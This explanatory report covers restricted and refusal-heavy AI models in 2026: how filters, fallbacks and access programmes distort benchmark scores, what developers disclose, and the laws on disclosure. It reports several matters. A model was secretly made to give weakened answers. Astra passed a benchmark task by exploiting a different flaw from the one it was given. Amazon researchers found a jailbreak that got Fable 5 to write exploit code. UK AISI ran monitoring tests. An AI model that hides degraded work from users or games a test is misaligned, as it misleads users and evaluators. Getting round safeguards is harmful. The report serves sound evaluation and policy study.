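# Restricted and refusal-heavy AI models: what developers disclose, and how outsiders assess what the models can do

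## What are restricted and refusal-heavy models, and what does it mean to measure one?

A restricted model is a model, or a version of one, that only vetted users or the developer's own staff may use. A refusal-heavy model is open to the public, but its safeguards block a large share of requests in some subjects. Developers limit models in these ways because a model that can find flaws in software or help design a virus for gene therapy is useful to defenders and doctors, but could also be useful to attackers.

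Buyers, researchers and governments want to know how capable such models are. Testers usually measure this by giving a model a series of tasks and counting how many it gets right. This works only if they can access the model and it attempts the tasks. Most outside testers cannot access a restricted model. When they test a refusal-heavy model, they may get no answer, or an answer from a different model.

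On 9 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are examples of refusal-heavy and restricted models. They are one underlying model in two configurations. The public can use Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, while only a small group of vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of them.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

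A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, has 150 programming tasks taken from real changes to open-source projects. A system card is a developer's report on its own model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains how FrontierCode is marked. The model receives a copy of a project's code and a description of one problem, and works alone until it submits a change. Tests that the model has not seen then check the change, and a second model marks some aspects of it against a list of criteria. A change counts as correct only if it meets every compulsory criterion. The pass rate is the share of tasks with a correct change, averaged over five attempts.

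The figure also depends on the harness, the software that passes each task to the model and carries out its commands. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic replaced its harness because runs timed out 2.7 times as often with the old one as with the new one, at one setting of the model's effort. The extra timeouts came from how the old harness waited for commands to finish, not from the model's programming skill.

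Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can hide an ability even when the model doesn't refuse. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a language model. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to the older model's best, but the transcripts showed that it usually judged the result good enough and stopped after one round of further improvement. Anthropic interpreted this as the newer model having the ability but using it less consistently.

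Refusals do more damage because marking does not detect them by default. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of the tool's documentation, a refused task is normally marked like any other and typically scores zero, and the score alone does not distinguish a refusal from a failure. Inspect does flag the refusal in its record of the model's output, where testers can find it. Testers who want a more obvious warning can switch on an option that turns refusals into errors.

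### Capability and willingness

The zero conflates things that need separate names. Underlying capability is what a model can do when it is tested well and no safeguard stops it. Available capability is what a given class of user gets from the model with its safeguards on. Willingness to comply is how readily the model, or the system around it, lets an attempt go ahead. A refusal is any response that withholds the requested work, whether the model or a separate filter caused it.

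Suppose a model could solve 90 of 100 chemistry problems, but a filter blocks 60 of the 100. If the model solves 36 of the remaining 40, its score is 36%. This score fairly describes what a member of the public gets from the model, but it is well below the 90% the model could solve without the filter.

Available capability also differs between users, so quoting it makes sense only if you say which users it applies to. Anthropic makes much the same distinction between underlying and available capability. It tests Mythos 5 to measure underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to measure what the general public experiences, and it labels which model it used. But Mythos 5 only approximates the underlying capability, because it has still been trained to decline harmful requests. Anthropic therefore ran some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version without that training.

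### One model, two configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in having safeguard classifiers, separate systems that screen requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

In its launch post, Anthropic named three subjects that the new classifiers covered. In cybersecurity, they blocked the exploitation of software flaws and other offensive tasks. In biology and chemistry, they blocked most requests, because Anthropic was no longer sure that its older, narrow filter for bioweapons questions was enough. They also screened for distillation, the practice of training a competing model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's system card adds a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models, which includes designing specialised chips or the infrastructure for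 very large training runs.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. But that share is an average over everything people use the model for. In the cyber capability tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic did not report results for Fable 5.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme it began in April 2026 to provide an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that defend critical software. It argues for keeping Mythos 5 within the programme because models of this class make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and because the same question can come from a security professional or a criminal. A filter applied only to the question cannot tell the two apart, but vetting the person who asks might. On biology, Anthropic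 judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it considered the model below its threshold for novel weapons.

### What stands between a tester and the model

Some refusals come from the model itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of several defences. Most professional testers use the API (application programming interface), which connects other software to the model. The API's reply includes a field that gives the reason the model stopped. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains that this field reads "refusal" both when the model declines and when a classifier blocks the request. Another field, the category, names the classifier. If the category is empty, the tester may not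 be able to tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the request.

According to Anthropic, the cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which is a simple detector, checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the values inside the model as it processes text). Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Activations exist only once the model has begun to process the text, so a flagged cyber request has already reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives a simpler account in which flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, which cannot be quite right for cyber requests.

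Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of its developer documentation, shows that a blocked request returns a successful response that has no content but includes the word "refusal" and a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A block can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues listed three categories. By September 2026 the documentation listed five, including a catch-all for other harms.

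A block is weak evidence that the request was dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that comes with a task can trigger a block even when the task alone would not.

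Fallback means passing a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model to answer. At launch, Anthropic's own apps automatically passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and showed the user a notice. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. The API returned a refusal with no answer unless the developer had asked for fallback. Bricken and colleagues warn that the developer must ask for it on every request.

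Even with fallback configured, evaluators need to check which model produced each reply. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system sends later requests in the same conversation that allow fallback to the substitute without trying Fable 5 first. Those later replies don't mark the switch, but they do name the model that answered. One flagged step early in a long task can therefore result in a different model doing much of the remaining work.

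For a short time Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company told WIRED, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June, that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's revised system card instead describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model, and confirms that the initial version altered the model's capabilities while it was active. The hidden safeguard was the worst design for measurement because testers can count refusals and filter out answers from Opus 4.8, but they would unknowingly score a weakened answer as the model's best.

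A trusted access programme gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Evaluators outside the programme cannot test that model at all, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that this made independent evaluation of Mythos 5 impossible. Anthropic did invite a few outside bodies to test it before release. Evaluators inside the programme need to know which safeguards are off. Anthropic planned to lift the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners, and to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

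Contract terms can prevent outsiders from testing a model even when it works well. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests, and has promised not to train on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, has a set of questions whose value depends on keeping them private. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 under those terms.

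Last, a developer may keep a model inside the company. Outsiders then have only what the developer publishes and what any invited testers report. Fable 5 was also unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks in June 2026, though for a different reason.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and its return

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because, as it later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

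The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests in the safety margin, meaning routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if the comparison is right, the Amazon report was evidence about the filter and showed little about what the model could do.

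Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026, Fortune) confirmed. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

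Five weeks later, on 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a filter change in the opposite direction, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. By September, Anthropic was also sending blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which it still uses for offensive cybersecurity. Someone who asked Fable 5 the same biology questions in June and again in September would have encountered a different filter and a different substitute model under the same product name.

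## What do developers publish about restricted models, and what must they publish?

Developers publish capability results for restricted models, sometimes in great detail. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although only invited organisations could use the model. Its later card for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5. But developers choose which tests to report and run most of them themselves, and readers often can't tell how much a model refused during a test. New laws require some disclosure, mostly as summaries.

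### OpenAI's restricted releases

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI released three restricted cybersecurity models, each a general model with extra training for security work. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and later gave the full version to verified defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

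The two newer models reach customers through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them the specialised models, which OpenAI has also trained to refuse less. Users of both tiers must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal attestations about their work. The demand came partly from defenders' frustration with refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had met high refusal rates across frontier models.

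Even approved customers don't all get the newest model at once. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, and The Indian Express reported that the company would extend it to the rest over the following weeks. On the day of that first release, OpenAI also made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to every Red customer.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, is a refusal-heavy model. OpenAI deployed it broadly, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the company limited security work to defensive tasks such as secure code review. OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It planned to offer advanced security work first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users.

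OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day, and its launch post *GPT‑6 Cyber* links to a card for that model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to its first customers without a card, promising to publish one "at a later date". Those customers had only the launch post and what OpenAI had already published about GPT-5.6, the underlying general model.

### The cyber scores

OpenAI has reported results on one test, ExploitGym, for all of these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test's 869 challenges, which come from C and C++ programs, the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. The model receives the source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn these into an exploit that runs its own code on a remote target and retrieves a hidden string, with no credit for partial progress. A second model then checks that the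 exploit used the intended flaw.

The table below also includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether it can find flaws in large JavaScript engines. The figures for GPT-6 Cyber are OpenAI's own, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

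| Model | Users at launch | Reported cyber scores | Refusals and safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Members of Project Glasswing | CyberGym 83.8% | No Fable 5 classifiers, but some trained refusals remain | Anthropic; Neowin |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders | CyberGym 85.6%; ExploitGym 39.5%; SEC-bench Pro 69.8% | Completed 57.3% of advanced cyber requests in a later OpenAI test | Neowin; OpenAI |
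| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red customers | ExploitGym 32.1% | Completed 95.0% of the same requests | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with advanced cyber work blocked | ExploitBench 100%; ExploitGym 42.4%; SRE-Bench 99.2% within four attempts | Public version refuses exploit creation | OpenAI; Android Central |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | ExploitGym 48.5%; web penetration testing 40.3% recall; RemoteExploitBench 95% | Failed one RemoteExploitBench task, for technical reasons | Help Net Security; ETV Bharat |

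OpenAI ran GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym in August and found that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better, so its score of 32.1% probably doesn't reflect a decline from GPT-5.5-Cyber's earlier 39.5%. According to a footnote, all the August runs used a new internal version of ExploitGym in more tightly isolated environments. The 39.5% predates that change. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated official version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software during a run. Someone who collected the scores from news reports could easily conclude that OpenAI's cyber models got worse over the summer.

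The comparison between 32.1% and 48.5% is safer because OpenAI makes it itself. The gain is 16.4 percentage points, or 51% in relative terms. Other GPT-6 Cyber scores come from smaller or newer tests. The model scored 95% on RemoteExploitBench and failed only one task, which implies that the test has about 20 tasks. In web penetration testing, it found 40.3% of the existing flaws (its recall), while Astra found 32%.

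OpenAI's completion rates measure how often a model attempts a request, not how often the resulting code runs. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how many each model attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, attempted 1.5% with the normal filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes them. The filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself declined nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber attempted 95.0%.

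A specialised model isn't better at everything, even within its own field. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol also did best on ExploitBench, where a model has to develop a flaw in V8 into a full exploit. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Publishing these results is some evidence of OpenAI's candour, although its post presents them in words and charts, with few exact scores.

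The August launch post has no results for mathematics, science or general programming. Readers can estimate these from the underlying general model's scores, but Sol's wins on two security tests show that extra training can weaken a model in other areas. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 is more useful because it covers ordinary programming benchmarks as well as security ones.

### Discoveries as evidence

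OpenAI also supports its claims by citing flaws that its models have found in real software. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, rated high severity. ETV Bharat reported that the model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had built exploits for 166 with the same testing system. The Indian Express reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

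Such discoveries are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because an outside party has to accept them and because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber found a flaw in V8, which Google fixed and gave a public identifier, CVE-2026-15903.

These figures are poor for comparing models, though. A count of 81 flaws means little unless readers also know the computing budget, the number of false alarms and how much OpenAI's researchers helped. The Linux figures are better because they include a total and an older model's result on the same system.

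Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's models on a mock power plant. According to Help Net Security, Dragos's chief AI officer said the model received almost no information about the site, identified the industrial equipment on its own and found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. This was an outside test of a restricted model, but Dragos ran it in partnership with OpenAI and on only one simulated site.

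### What a full system card adds

Astra's card is far more informative than the August launch post. Outside cybersecurity, OpenAI reported scores for health advice, machine learning and debugging. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical usefulness, compared with 60.5 for Sol. OpenAI later found that it had misconfigured the health tests and published revised scores on 22 September. Astra also found and fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. The card also reports that Astra did worse than Sol at designing DNA sequences, beating a freely available design tool in 11.27% of cases, compared with 13.7% for Sol.

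OpenAI also cast doubt on Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, published flaw and used it to take control of the program. The task still counted as a success. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

The most important claim in the card is Astra's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, one day after reaching that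 view. In September it concluded that Astra was Critical.

Much of the support for that rating comes from OpenAI's own staff, who had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra had source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, but the staff were not allowed to give it ideas. It had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The staff then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra exploited the kernel within 12 hours.

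Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the part of the rating about well-defended systems relies mainly on OpenAI's own tests. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and the time and computing budgets may have too. OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and exploit details from its tests because some systems may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't repeat those tests yet.

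Two other outside groups ran narrower tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one, with OpenAI's classifiers off. UK AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It had little time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts with tools. It also found that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, up to 80% of them on long simulated cyberattacks. The public learned all three groups' results from OpenAI's card, which is weaker evidence than a report published by the testers themselves.

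### The proposal to report results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a standard for such disclosure in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They argued that companies should test each frontier model twice for dangerous capabilities, once without safeguards and once with the safeguards that users will face. The version without safeguards should not refuse anything. That version may not exist, because developers often teach a model skills and refusals in the same round of training. The company would then have to make a helpful-only model for the test.

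The result without safeguards estimates the harm an attacker could do after getting past them. An attacker might use a jailbreak, steal the model's weights, or undo its refusals through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. The result with safeguards estimates what an attacker could get from the product as sold, but it is only a lower bound because someone may later find a new jailbreak.

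Bowen and colleagues argued that either result can mislead on its own. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a chemical weapon. If the underlying model knows little chemistry, the company could probably release its weights without much risk. If it knows a great deal, only the refusals keep attackers from using that knowledge, so the company needs to protect the weights and restrict fine-tuning. A model that attempts dangerous requests but can't fulfil them may be safe to release, though its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one.

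In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to get past the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. They reported that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, so a knowledge test alone would have rated the two models about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

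The study shows why the distinction is useful, but not how dangerous the models were. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that its cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. Answering chemistry exam questions is also much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon.

Their review of company practice found that hardly anyone reported both results:

- OpenAI came closest. It gave scores for o1 before and after safeguards and described its methods.
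- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define the term or report results with safeguards on.
- Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and noted that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate.
- Meta gave one sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a separate cybersecurity study, models that it described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
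- Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen refused harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation at all for V3.

Outside evaluators mostly tested the versions with safeguards, probably because companies gave them nothing else.

Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies be legally required to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, along with the version without safeguards for testing. Companies would not have to publish everything, but the public would learn, at a minimum, whether a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Limiting publication in this way answers the objection that detailed results could help attackers, but the public would have to trust a regulator that has the staff to check the results.

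### How far the 2026 disclosures meet it

Anthropic has improved a lot since the review, as its separate testing of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows. The main gap is the missing cybersecurity results for Fable 5. Readers can infer that the filters blocked most of the cybersecurity tests, but they have no block rate to compare with the next model's.

OpenAI's card for Astra meets the standard best in biology. For tests of whether the model could help a novice, OpenAI reported both a raw score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of laboratory questions, the raw score was 63% and the adjusted score was 90%. Only the adjusted score exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%, so the raw score alone would have suggested a safer model.

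OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model on tests of whether it could help an expert design something new, and the scores differed little. On predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, both far below the threshold of 0.75. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only version did slightly worse, at 0.35 compared with 0.40. Bowen and colleagues had assumed that a version without safeguards would be at least as capable as the one on sale. The protein result suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on that assumption. OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores as its main result.

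Progress on common methods has been slower. Astra's card alone uses two ways of handling refusals. OpenAI's adjusted biology scores count refused questions as correct, while SecureBio excludes them, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The changes to ExploitGym cause a similar problem when comparing one model with the next.

Results with safeguards on are also hard to piece together. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public product, and warned that the tests measured only one layer of defence. Researchers can use the results to judge how well refusal training works, but not to determine what a determined member of the public could get from Astra.

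Access for outsiders has improved most. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers could mostly test only the finished product, whereas SecureBio got helpful-only and safeguarded versions of Astra before its release. But OpenAI arranged the testing that SecureBio took part in, and the proposal called for access that a company could not refuse.

### What the law requires

Bowen and colleagues surveyed the law in early 2025 and found little that would force companies to report results both with and without safeguards. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, did not explicitly require it. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, but the code was not yet final.

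California then passed a different law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

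Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A release to a small group of vetted customers therefore appears to count. The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see these summaries.

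The law leaves developers discretion over what to publish, as GPT-5.6-Cyber shows. On launch day, OpenAI published its conclusion that the model was High but not Critical and postponed the fuller evaluations. Whether that would satisfy SB 53 depends on how much detail a summary needs and whether extra training for security work makes a model "substantially modified". The law doesn't require developers to publish benchmark scores, or results both with and without safeguards.

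Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They can clearly redact details of an unpatched flaw. Withholding an overall score on safety grounds would be harder to justify, but a company might still call the score a trade secret. SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to access a model, including versions with fewer safeguards.

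New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors could catch a company breaking its own safety policy, but the public would not necessarily learn more about what a model can do.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and document the results for the European Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to publish that documentation. The duties apply once a provider places a model on the EU market. According to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the duties don't cover a model used purely for internal processes if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

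The final Code of Practice, from July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each of their models with systemic risk. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

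The Code goes further than SB 53 on access for outsiders. After releasing a model, signatories should give independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. A company can avoid this by showing that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The company also largely decides which evaluators are suitable, so a researcher it turns away has no automatic right to test the model.

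## Why do developers hold capability results back?

Developers decide separately who may use a powerful model and what to publish about its abilities. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations but published a system card of more than 240 pages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but didn't name the products the model broke into during testing.

Restricting access already keeps people from using a model to do harm, so withholding results only guards against harmful use of the results themselves. An attacker can do little with a benchmark score for a model they can't run. Technical details are more dangerous, because a description of an unrepaired software flaw could help an attacker who has a different model or none at all. The risk of publishing those details may therefore be a poor reason to withhold the overall score.

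### The precedent of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version, but not the training data or training code.

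But OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model's scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score at least 92%. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had chosen the sample texts by hand and that a good sample usually took a few tries.

The company then released larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model nine months after the announcement. It gave outside partners the larger versions early to study. Before the last stage, OpenAI warned that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already released, could still change its plans. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, cited minimal evidence of misuse as one of several reasons for continuing.

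When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined groups could build such a model themselves. It had also learned that software has more trouble detecting text from larger models. The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

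Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. A later staged release failed. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

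### What developers said in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its cybersecurity skills, which "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic's Logan Graham said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It had first tried the model internally and with a smaller group, and he called the feedback "overwhelmingly clear".

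Anthropic's explanation supports restricting who can use the model, but the company argued for openness about results. It thought it was important to document the model while it developed safeguards for later ones.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation for Astra's safeguards. It wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had "significantly strengthened our protections against the model taking harmful cyber actions", referring to both misuse by people and harmful behaviour by the model itself. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced the preliminary finding on Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), explaining that "it's important to be transparent with the public" and with security and safety specialists.

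OpenAI said of GPT-6 Cyber that as models improve, "we are also seeing more attempts to use them to cause harm", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. This is a reason to vet users rather than to withhold results, and OpenAI published several of the model's scores on the same day.

Developers have stated some of the possible reasons for restriction or secrecy. Others are inferences from their incentives.

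| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People could misuse the model or its detailed results | Stated by Anthropic and OpenAI | Restricting users; withholding details of attacks |
| Maintainers must first repair the flaws | Stated by Anthropic and OpenAI | Withholding details for a limited time; giving defenders early access |
| Rivals could copy the model or learn what is possible | Copying stated by Anthropic; the rest mostly inferred | Controls on users; withholding training methods |
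| Test questions lose value once exposed | Stated by Anthropic and ARC Prize | Keeping the questions private |
| An unfinished model changes too fast | Inferred | Delaying a full report |
| Testing is costly | Inferred | Running fewer tests |
| Results can bring legal or regulatory consequences | Inferred | At most, telling regulators before the public |

### Misuse and unrepaired flaws

The best-documented reason for withholding results is that software maintainers need time to fix the flaws a model finds. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's testing team sorted the model's reports by severity, and professional contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. When the post appeared, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Carlini and colleagues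 wrote that "it would be irresponsible for us to disclose details" of the rest.

Anthropic still published overall results for Mythos Preview. The model built working exploits 181 times for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. These totals show a large gain in ability without revealing how to build the exploits.

Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published a hash for each of several withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and finding a different document with the same code is practically impossible. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw it describes, once the disclosure process was complete. Readers can then recompute the hash and confirm that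 Anthropic did not write or alter the document after publishing the hash. Until then, they can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious, and they can never tell from a hash how many attempts failed.

OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" and three critical ones in a popular database, but did not name either product while it worked with others to fix the flaws.

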